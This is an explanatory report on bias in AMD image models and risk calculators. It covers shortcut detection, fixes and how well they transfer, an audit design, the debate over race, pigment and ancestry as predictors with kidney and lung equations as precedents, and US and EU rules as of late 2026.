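The researchers then weakened the influence of the suspect areas without retraining the models. In photographs of faces, where models had learned to associate blond hair with women, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21 to 75 per cent for one type of network. For the chest X-rays, it rose only from 26 to 30 per cent for that type and fell slightly for the other. The method works poorly when a shortcut has no clear location.

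That would be a serious problem for pigment, which colours the whole fundus. The method also needs images that line up, so auditors would have to flip the images of left eyes and align every photograph on the fovea and optic disc. Even then, drusen would not line up, because they appear in different places in different people. The researchers tested the method on sex, not race or pigment.

A pattern that occurs in only some images can disappear when a method combines the whole dataset. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute a map for each image and group similar maps. They found several patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates. In an AMD audit, this could help separate a shortcut that appears only in one camera's images, such as a dark border, from a model's response to the fundus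 itself.

### Remedies and their costs

Before choosing a remedy, a developer must decide why a group and a diagnosis are linked. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every method of measuring or reducing bias depends on causal assumptions, because opposing explanations can fit the same training data. The developer should remove a link that data collection created, but removing one that reflects a real difference in risk will make the model's probabilities less accurate.

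Balancing the data is the simplest remedy. When Brown and colleagues matched the ages of patients with and without fluid around the lungs, errors became more equal and the AUROC did not fall (0.882 before, 0.883 after).

Training on equal numbers of patients from each group is not enough to remove racial gaps in a model's errors. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some networks on 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories, discarding about 85 per cent of their images to do so. The racial gap in false positives was 9.6 per 100, compared with 8.9 for networks trained on the full data. Findings could still be more common in one group than another in the balanced set, and the classifiers built on these networks were trained on unbalanced data. For AMD, a developer would have to make the share of diseased eyes equal across levels of pigment.

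Synthetic images could fill gaps in training data without discarding real images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes software that generates chest X-rays and fundus photographs for chosen demographic groups, including combinations missing from its training data. The paper measures quality partly by how closely each group's synthetic images resemble real ones overall. For fundus photographs, it also uses classifiers to check signs of glaucoma. Similar checks for AMD could fail on dark fundi, because a classifier that misreads them could pass synthetic images with the wrong drusen.

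Augmentation randomly varies features of the training images, such as brightness or colour, so that these features no longer predict the diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites evidence that ordinary augmentation can substantially reduce the potential for demographic shortcuts in chest X-rays. In fundus photographs, strong colour changes could also hide useful signs, such as the red of a haemorrhage or the dark clumps of RPE pigment in AMD.

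Adversarial removal trains a model to diagnose disease while penalising it for using features that reveal a patient attribute. In Brown and colleagues' data with the widened age gap, this roughly halved the inequality in errors and slightly reduced accuracy. Other methods subtract the attribute from the features after training. Askari and Golnari tested one such method only with small classifiers on fixed features, so its effect on a fully retrained model is unknown.

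Removing all information about an attribute such as race from a model's features can also remove signs of disease. If AMD affects 5.4 per cent of one group and 2.4 per cent of another of equal size, 69 per cent of the people with AMD belong to the first group. A perfectly accurate diagnosis therefore contains some information about group membership, and a model whose features contained none could not be perfectly accurate.

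*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. In its chest X-ray experiments, the researchers deleted half the images of women with a particular finding, making that finding more common in men. They checked for information about sex both overall and separately among patients with and without the finding. The separate check is more useful for AMD because a model's score should not depend on pigment among eyes with the same grade of disease, but may depend on it across all eyes because the disease is less common in one group.

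A model also needs information about pigment to interpret brightness. In the druse example, a brightness of 100 was background in the eye with a light choroid, while 99 was a druse in the eye with a darker one. A model without information about the background could not tell them apart. Comparing each spot with its surroundings only partly solves this, because the druse's contrast also differed between the two eyes. A model that did not account for pigment could overestimate drusen in dark eyes or miss faint ones in light eyes. The aim should be to stop the model from using pigment as evidence of AMD while still allowing it to use pigment to interpret lesions.

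### When a corrected model moves to another hospital

A remedy that works at one hospital can fail at another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from one American hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including balancing and adversarial removal. Several of the alternatives narrowed the differences in error rates between groups at that hospital with little loss of AUROC.

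The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, models with more equal errors across age groups at the first hospital also had more equal errors elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For a collapsed lung, models with more equal errors across groups defined by sex and race at the first hospital tended to have less equal errors elsewhere (−0.50). The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and weak in three more.

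Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding is a poor guide to unequal errors, because the comparisons differ. Among models trained on the same skewed data, those that encode an attribute more strongly may also use it more, but models trained on different data can encode it equally strongly and use it to very different degrees.

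Later studies have not resolved the concern. In the preprocessing experiment, the model trained on unaltered X-rays had an average racial gap in diagnostic AUROC more than twice as large at the second hospital as at the first. Yang and colleagues' only retinal test was for retinopathy and compared ages and sexes, so how well pigment corrections transfer in AMD models remains untested.

### An audit for an AMD model

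The main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. *A Disease-specific Retinal Aging Biomarker for Predicting Progression* (2026) notes that AREDS and AREDS2, the two American trials behind its AMD model, recruited predominantly white participants. An audit on the same data could not show how well a model works on very dark fundi. Auditors would need a new sample with enough AMD cases at every level of pigmentation, ideally from several clinics with different cameras.

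Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of AMD in light fundi and 70 per cent in dark ones. An audit would need about 290 people with AMD in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference. At the pooled rate of early AMD in African populations, about 4,100 people would have to be examined to find enough cases for the dark-fundus group. If photographs from 35 per cent of them failed the quality check, as in UK Biobank, the number would rise to about 6,300. Recruiting known patients through eye clinics would be cheaper, but the people without AMD would need to come from the same clinics.

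The audit could proceed as follows:

1. Take a colour fundus photograph and an OCT scan of each eye at the same visit, and record the camera, the exposure and whether staff widened the pupils.
2. Have at least two graders identify early AMD, geographic atrophy and wet AMD from both kinds of image, without seeing the model's output or the person's ethnicity or genotype.
3. Record age, sex and self-reported ethnicity, and compute the RPS, if possible from a photograph taken before any advanced AMD.
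4. With consent, determine each person's genotype at the *HERC2* eye-colour variant and estimate genetic ancestry.
5. Before running the model, fix its cut-off and decide how large a difference in missed disease would be unacceptable.
6. Compare errors by ethnicity, by pigment within each ethnic group, and by *HERC2* genotype among people of similar ancestry, keeping clinics separate and both eyes of a person together.
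7. Recolour a sample of photographs, confirm that the graders' scores do not change, and run the model again.

Unlike the pigment score, genotype cannot change with disease. It works best where both alleles are common, so it would be of little use in a population where almost everyone has the darker allele. It also cannot separate the effect of fundus pigment from that of a dark iris.

The combination of results would suggest what to do next.

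| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors differ between ethnic groups but not with pigment within them | Age, camera, other disease or ancestry | Compare similar patients photographed with the same camera |
| AUROC is equal, but the model misses more AMD in dark fundi | Lower scores for dark fundi | Check the cut-off and the accuracy of the probabilities |
| AUROC is lower in dark fundi | Lesions harder to recognise, or too few training examples | Improve exposure and add graded images |
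| Recolouring changes the diagnosis but not the graders' scores | Reliance on background colour | Balance or augment the training data, then retest |
| False positives rise with each darker *HERC2* allele | Errors caused by pigment or by underexposure | Repeat with widened pupils and matched exposure |

The results should also include the photographs that the software rejects. If it rejects 30 per cent of dark fundi and 10 per cent of light ones, people with dark fundi go without a diagnosis three times as often, however accurate the software is on the rest. Auditors should report rejection rates by pigment and grade the rejected eyes from their OCT scans to find out how much AMD went undetected because of the rejections.

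## Whether a risk tool should use race, ancestry or measured pigment

An image model can pick up pigment or race without anyone intending it to, but the developers of a risk calculator choose each predictor, and a doctor or patient types it in. Whether they should include race depends partly on what the calculator is for.

### Prediction, explanation and treatment

A tool can estimate risk from a proxy instead of a direct cause. UMass Chan Medical School's *AMD Risk Score Calculator*, which estimates a person's chance of progressing to advanced AMD, uses education as a predictor. A degree isn't thought to protect the macula, but people with more schooling tend to smoke less and see doctors more often, and years of schooling are easier to record than a lifetime of habits.

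If race predicts AMD, the reason could be melanin, *CFH*, diet or access to eye examinations, and the prediction may be equally good in each case. The correlation alone therefore does not explain the disease. Saying that race "explains" part of the risk only restates that the groups differ in risk.

Choosing a treatment requires evidence about who benefits. If a supplement cut everyone's risk of late AMD by a quarter, it would prevent four cases per 100 people whose risk is 16 per cent, but only one per 100 people whose risk is 4 per cent. In that case, a risk estimate would help identify who gains more, but only a trial can test whether the supplement works equally well in everyone. UMass Chan Medical School suggests using its score for "prescribing appropriate therapies", among other purposes, but a probability of progression does not show which therapy is appropriate.

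Race can therefore be a usable predictor but a poor explanation and a poor guide to treatment. For example, even if trials showed that a complement-blocking drug worked better in people with the European form of *CFH*, race would be an unreliable way to choose who receives it, because a Black patient may have inherited the gene from a European ancestor.

### What AMD calculators ask for

The UMass Chan calculator's predictors include genetic variants, age, sex, education, body-mass index and smoking, but not race. *Proposal of a Simpler Eye‐Level Risk Model Incorporating Reticular Pseudodrusen* uses only signs in the eyes. It gives one point each for large drusen, pigment abnormalities, reticular pseudodrusen (net-like deposits that lie above the RPE instead of beneath it) and late AMD in the other eye. The three-year risk of late AMD is about 4 per cent with no points and doubles with each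 point, reaching 64 per cent with four.

OHSU's *Advanced AMD Risk Calculator*, which is for eye doctors, requires retinal examination results, but genetic data are optional. Its instructions warn that the estimates describe groups of similar patients and cannot determine whether a particular person will develop advanced AMD. This also applies to every figure in this section.

At least one published risk score uses race. *The Application of Genetic Risk Scores in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* describes a model by Chiu and colleagues that combines race with age, sex, education, smoking and three retinal signs. The data came from AREDS, an American trial, and the Blue Mountains Eye Study in Australia. *A Datasheet for the Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS)* lists white race among the risk factors found in the trial, alongside smoking, high blood pressure and less education. But AREDS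 recruited mostly white participants, so the estimate for everyone else is based on few people. 2 Minute Medicine also lists the narrow study population as a limitation of the score.

Once a doctor has examined the eye, race probably adds little to the risk estimate. The gap in MESA, 5.4 per cent against 2.4 per cent, is a ratio of 2.25, which would be worth slightly more than one point in the eye-level score, where each point doubles the risk. The real contribution should be smaller, because the score already counts large drusen, which are less common in Black people.

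Race is also a crude way to decide who should have an examination. In MESA, 7.4 per cent of Black participants aged 75 to 84 had AMD, more than the 5.4 per cent among white participants of all ages. The National Eye Institute's patient guide mentions being "Caucasian" as a risk factor, but it does not set screening rules. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against vision screening in older adults without symptoms, whatever their race.

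### Two patients

Consider a Black patient with a light fundus and a white patient with a dark one. Suppose that 90 per cent of Black people and 10 per cent of white people have dark fundi, and that a developer has records for equal numbers of Black and white people. In these records, 2.4 per cent of the Black people and 5.4 per cent of the white people have AMD, as in MESA.

A race-based tool gives the Black patient a risk of 2.4 per cent and the white patient 5.4 per cent. A pigment-based tool gives each patient the average recorded risk of everyone with the same fundus colour. Which tool comes closer to the patients' true risk depends on why the groups differ.

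| Cause of the gap | Patient | True risk | Race-based tool | Pigment-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | Black, light fundus | 5.8% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Pigment | White, dark fundus | 2.0% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Other genes | Black, light fundus | 2.4% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Other genes | White, dark fundus | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Unequal diagnosis | Black, light fundus | 6.0% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Unequal diagnosis | White, dark fundus | 6.0% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

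If pigment causes the whole gap between the two groups, risks of 5.8 per cent for light fundi and 2.0 per cent for dark ones reproduce the group averages. In that case the pigment-based tool is right and the race-based tool ranks the two patients in the wrong order. A clinic that used the race-based tool to recall everyone above 4 per cent would recall the wrong patient.

If the gap is caused by other genes that are unrelated to pigment within each group, the race-based tool is right on average. The pigment-based tool wrongly gives the Black patient a risk close to the white average, because nine in ten people with light fundi are white. In practice, a light fundus in a Black patient may also indicate more European ancestry, which would put the true risk somewhere between the two figures.

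In the table's unequal-diagnosis scenario, 6 per cent of each group has AMD, but doctors record 90 per cent of cases in white people and only 40 per cent in Black people. Each tool is then badly wrong for one patient. Such uneven recording could not have happened in MESA, which photographed everyone, but it could affect a tool built from medical records.

A tool that used both race and pigment would get the first two cases right, because the data would show which one was associated with more AMD when the other was held constant. It would still fail in the third case, because undiagnosed patients are recorded as healthy. The tool would learn to predict less AMD in Black people, and adding more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

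### The argument over race in clinical algorithms

The case for including race is that it can improve decisions for each patient. Suppose that the recorded risks of 5.4 per cent for white patients and 2.4 per cent for Black patients are correct, and that an examination is worthwhile above 4 per cent. A tool without race gives everyone the average risk, 3.9 per cent, and recommends no examinations. Adding race leads it to recommend examinations for white patients, who benefit, without changing its advice for Black patients. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) argue more generally in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* that patients of every race benefit when doctors consider race along with other predictors.

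Leaving out race can also harm the group the omission is meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer but were less likely to report a family history of it. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 per cent in white participants but had no detectable effect in Black participants, probably because many did not know about their relatives' illnesses.

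The researchers compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history differ between groups. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Including race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66 to 74 per cent, which could give more of them access to screening. It hardly improved how well the model ranked Black participants against one another, raising the AUROC from 0.608 to 0.611.

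Family history of AMD could be unreliable for the same reason. Suppose that in each of two groups, a fifth of people have a parent with AMD, and that these people have a 10 per cent risk of AMD themselves, compared with 4 per cent for everyone else. If doctors diagnosed 80 per cent of the affected parents in group A and 40 per cent in group B, people who report no family history would have a risk of 4.3 per cent in group A and 4.8 per cent in group B, so the error would be small.

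However, a race term in an AMD calculator would lower Black patients' estimated risk, whereas in the cancer model it raised their estimated risk. A lower estimate would spare them some unnecessary appointments if it were correct, but would lead to more missed diagnoses if it came from diagnoses already missed. Zink and colleagues themselves warn that adjusting for race may not help when a model learns from biased diagnoses.

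Better predictions may also make little difference to patients. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race and ethnicity made estimates of diabetes risk substantially more accurate but brought only modest clinical gains. Most people's risk is far enough from the screening cut-off that they get the same recommendation either way. Those whose recommendation changes tend to be near the cut-off, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening are almost equal.

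The main objection to race terms is that they can make the effects of social inequality look like fixed biological traits. At an event described by the National Academies, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts argued that race is a political category that affects health through social inequality, including structural racism. A calculator that subtracts points for being Black can also direct care away from Black patients. The American Heart Association's heart failure score, for example, added three points for patients who were not Black, which put Black patients in a lower-risk category. The association gave no rationale for this.

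Defenders can reply that a social category may predict disease precisely because inequality harms health. That answers the claim that race has no place in prediction, but not a further objection by two critics, Jones and Cerdeña. In The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, Jones argues that doctors' use of race encourages people to think of it as real and to use it more widely. This harm would occur outside the clinic, so no measure of a model's accuracy could detect it. It is also hard to weigh against the benefit of a more accurate prediction, because there is no good estimate of its size.

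Manski and Mullahy take a position between the two. They told The EDU Ledger that medicine needs race only until researchers can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. Manski also acknowledged that racial categories miss some of the differences between people. But a temporary proxy can last a long time, because users have little reason to replace a tool that works tolerably well. The race term in kidney equations lasted for more than twenty years. Roberts sees the persistence of race correction as a sign that some in medicine are unwilling to change.

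### Kidney and lung equations

Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had faster measured filtration than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, although the evidence was weak. The widely used 2009 equation multiplied the estimated filtration rate by 1.159 for Black patients.

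Including race in a kidney function equation could change a patient's treatment. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.4 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation estimates a filtration rate of 21.5 if his doctor records him as Black and 18.5 otherwise. American patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when the rate falls to 20, so he would qualify only if he were not recorded as Black. A 2021 equation without race gives 19.8 in either case.

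Removing race from the equation changed its errors but didn't eliminate them. When the developers compared the estimates with directly measured filtration, the old equation was about 4 units too high in Black participants and nearly right in others. The new equation was about 4 units too low in Black participants and 4 too high in others. Adding cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups.

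In 2023, the US transplant network told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black kidney transplant candidates whom the old equation had held back. By March 2024, hospitals had credited more than 14,000 of them with extra waiting time, two years on average. These figures do not show how many more people received a kidney or lived longer as a result.

Lung tests compare the amount of air a person can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many laboratories also lowered the expected amount for Black patients, often by 10 to 15 per cent, because Black people had smaller average lung volumes in surveys. Body proportions may explain part of that difference, but polluted air, poverty and childhood illness may also contribute. If the expected volume is 4.4 litres, a patient who breathes out 3.3 litres has 75 per cent of it. Lowering the expected volume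 by 15 per cent raises the result to 88 per cent, which can make a damaged lung look normal.

In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing race-specific lung-function equations with one set for everyone, based on an average across populations, without adding a new measurement in place of race. Researchers who modelled the effects in the United States projected that many more Black people, and fewer white people, would count as having impaired lungs. They projected that disability payments to Black veterans would rise by more than a billion dollars a year, but that some Black applicants would no longer qualify for physically demanding jobs. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so a race term can greatly change who qualifies for payments and jobs without improving predictions.

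### Why AMD is a different case

For kidneys, researchers could check each equation against measured filtration, and cystatin C gave them a second marker for estimating it. In AMD, the retinal pigment score (RPS) is a candidate to replace race, but researchers do not know how much of the racial gap in AMD it accounts for. A clinic could compute the score from a photograph it already takes. Abraham Olvera-Barrios and Anand Rajesh, who helped develop it, told Eye News that it could add information about a person's risk of eye disease, and described its link with AMD as a subject for future research.

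Nobody has shown that the score improves AMD predictions, and in UK Biobank it had no significant association with AMD. This is a more immediate problem than its unproven causal role, which would not by itself rule out the score as a predictor, just as it does not rule out education. The genetic evidence that darker eyes protect against AMD comes from Europeans and may depend heavily on one gene region.

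Causation matters when a tool is used in a new population. In the two-patient example, when other genes caused the gap, the pigment-based tool predicted more AMD in light fundi only because most of them belonged to white people. That prediction would fail in a country with a different mix of ancestry and pigment. The tool would also have been using pigment as a proxy for race. To avoid this, a developer could check whether pigment predicts AMD within each ethnic group and include it only if it does.

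A genetic risk calculator may need to know a patient's genetic ancestry to interpret a gene. Results in African-ancestry veterans suggest that two copies of the Y402H risk allele would nearly double the odds of AMD on European haplotypes but raise them by only 14 per cent on African ones. A calculator that used European figures for everyone would therefore overestimate the allele's effect in many Black patients. Whole-genome ancestry would not fully solve this, because the calculator would need the local ancestry at *CFH*. A better solution would be to find the causal variant and test for it directly.

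Once a doctor has examined someone's retina, the evidence favours a risk calculator that uses age, smoking and signs of disease in the eye, but not race or pigment. Its developers should still record race to check whether the predicted risks match what happens in each group. If they do not match, the developers could add a race term, but they should first rule out missed diagnoses and then look for a measured trait that explains the difference. Pigment should be tested as one such trait, in a long-term study with the same standard of follow-up for everyone.

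### The rules in December 2026

US law does not ban the use of race in clinical tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The decision-tool section of the federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) forbids hospitals, clinics and insurers from discriminating through the tools they use. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The regulation's definition of a decision tool includes non-automated tools, so it covers paper scoring charts as well as software.

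The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. A federal court later struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces the regulation, and its 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, explains how the regulation applies to the old kidney equation, which had led to fewer referrals and transplant listings for Black patients. A hospital that kept using the equation would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients did not miss out on a referral because they were recorded as Black. By the same reasoning, a clinic using an AMD score with a race term should check whether Black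 patients lose follow-up appointments because of it. The letter adds that race may attract more scrutiny than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

It is less clear how the regulation applies to an image model with no racial input. The general ban covers all tools, but the duty to identify risky ones applies only to tools whose inputs measure a protected trait. The letter also discusses pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin although nobody enters their race. It says hospitals may have to reduce that risk too, for instance by training staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble. An AMD model that misreads dark fundi seems closely comparable. It is also unclear whether a pigment score would count as an input that measures "color", a term the regulation does not define.

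In July 2026, the US health department (HHS) ended liability for unintended unequal effects under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that law, so enforcement against a model that merely performs worse in one group may become less likely. The change offers less protection for a calculator that asks for race, because it uses race openly.

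Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what a tool contains. Since January 2025, certified health-record software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it offers, including its training data, validation and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A new rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes that requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, and some parts on 1 January 2027. Hospitals will still have to identify tools that use race, but they will depend more on what vendors choose to disclose. The Section 1557 regulation does not specifically require anyone to test a model's accuracy by race or pigment, and the civil rights office's letter lists audits only as one option.

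The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about testing. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, which will include most diagnostic models. The Act does not forbid race as a predictor, but developers of these models will have to use data that adequately represent the intended patients and examine them for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination.

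These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The original text set a date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Once they apply, developers will be able to use data on racial or ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, for example that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. Developers of retinal models could do part of this work with the pigment score, which requires no data on ethnicity.
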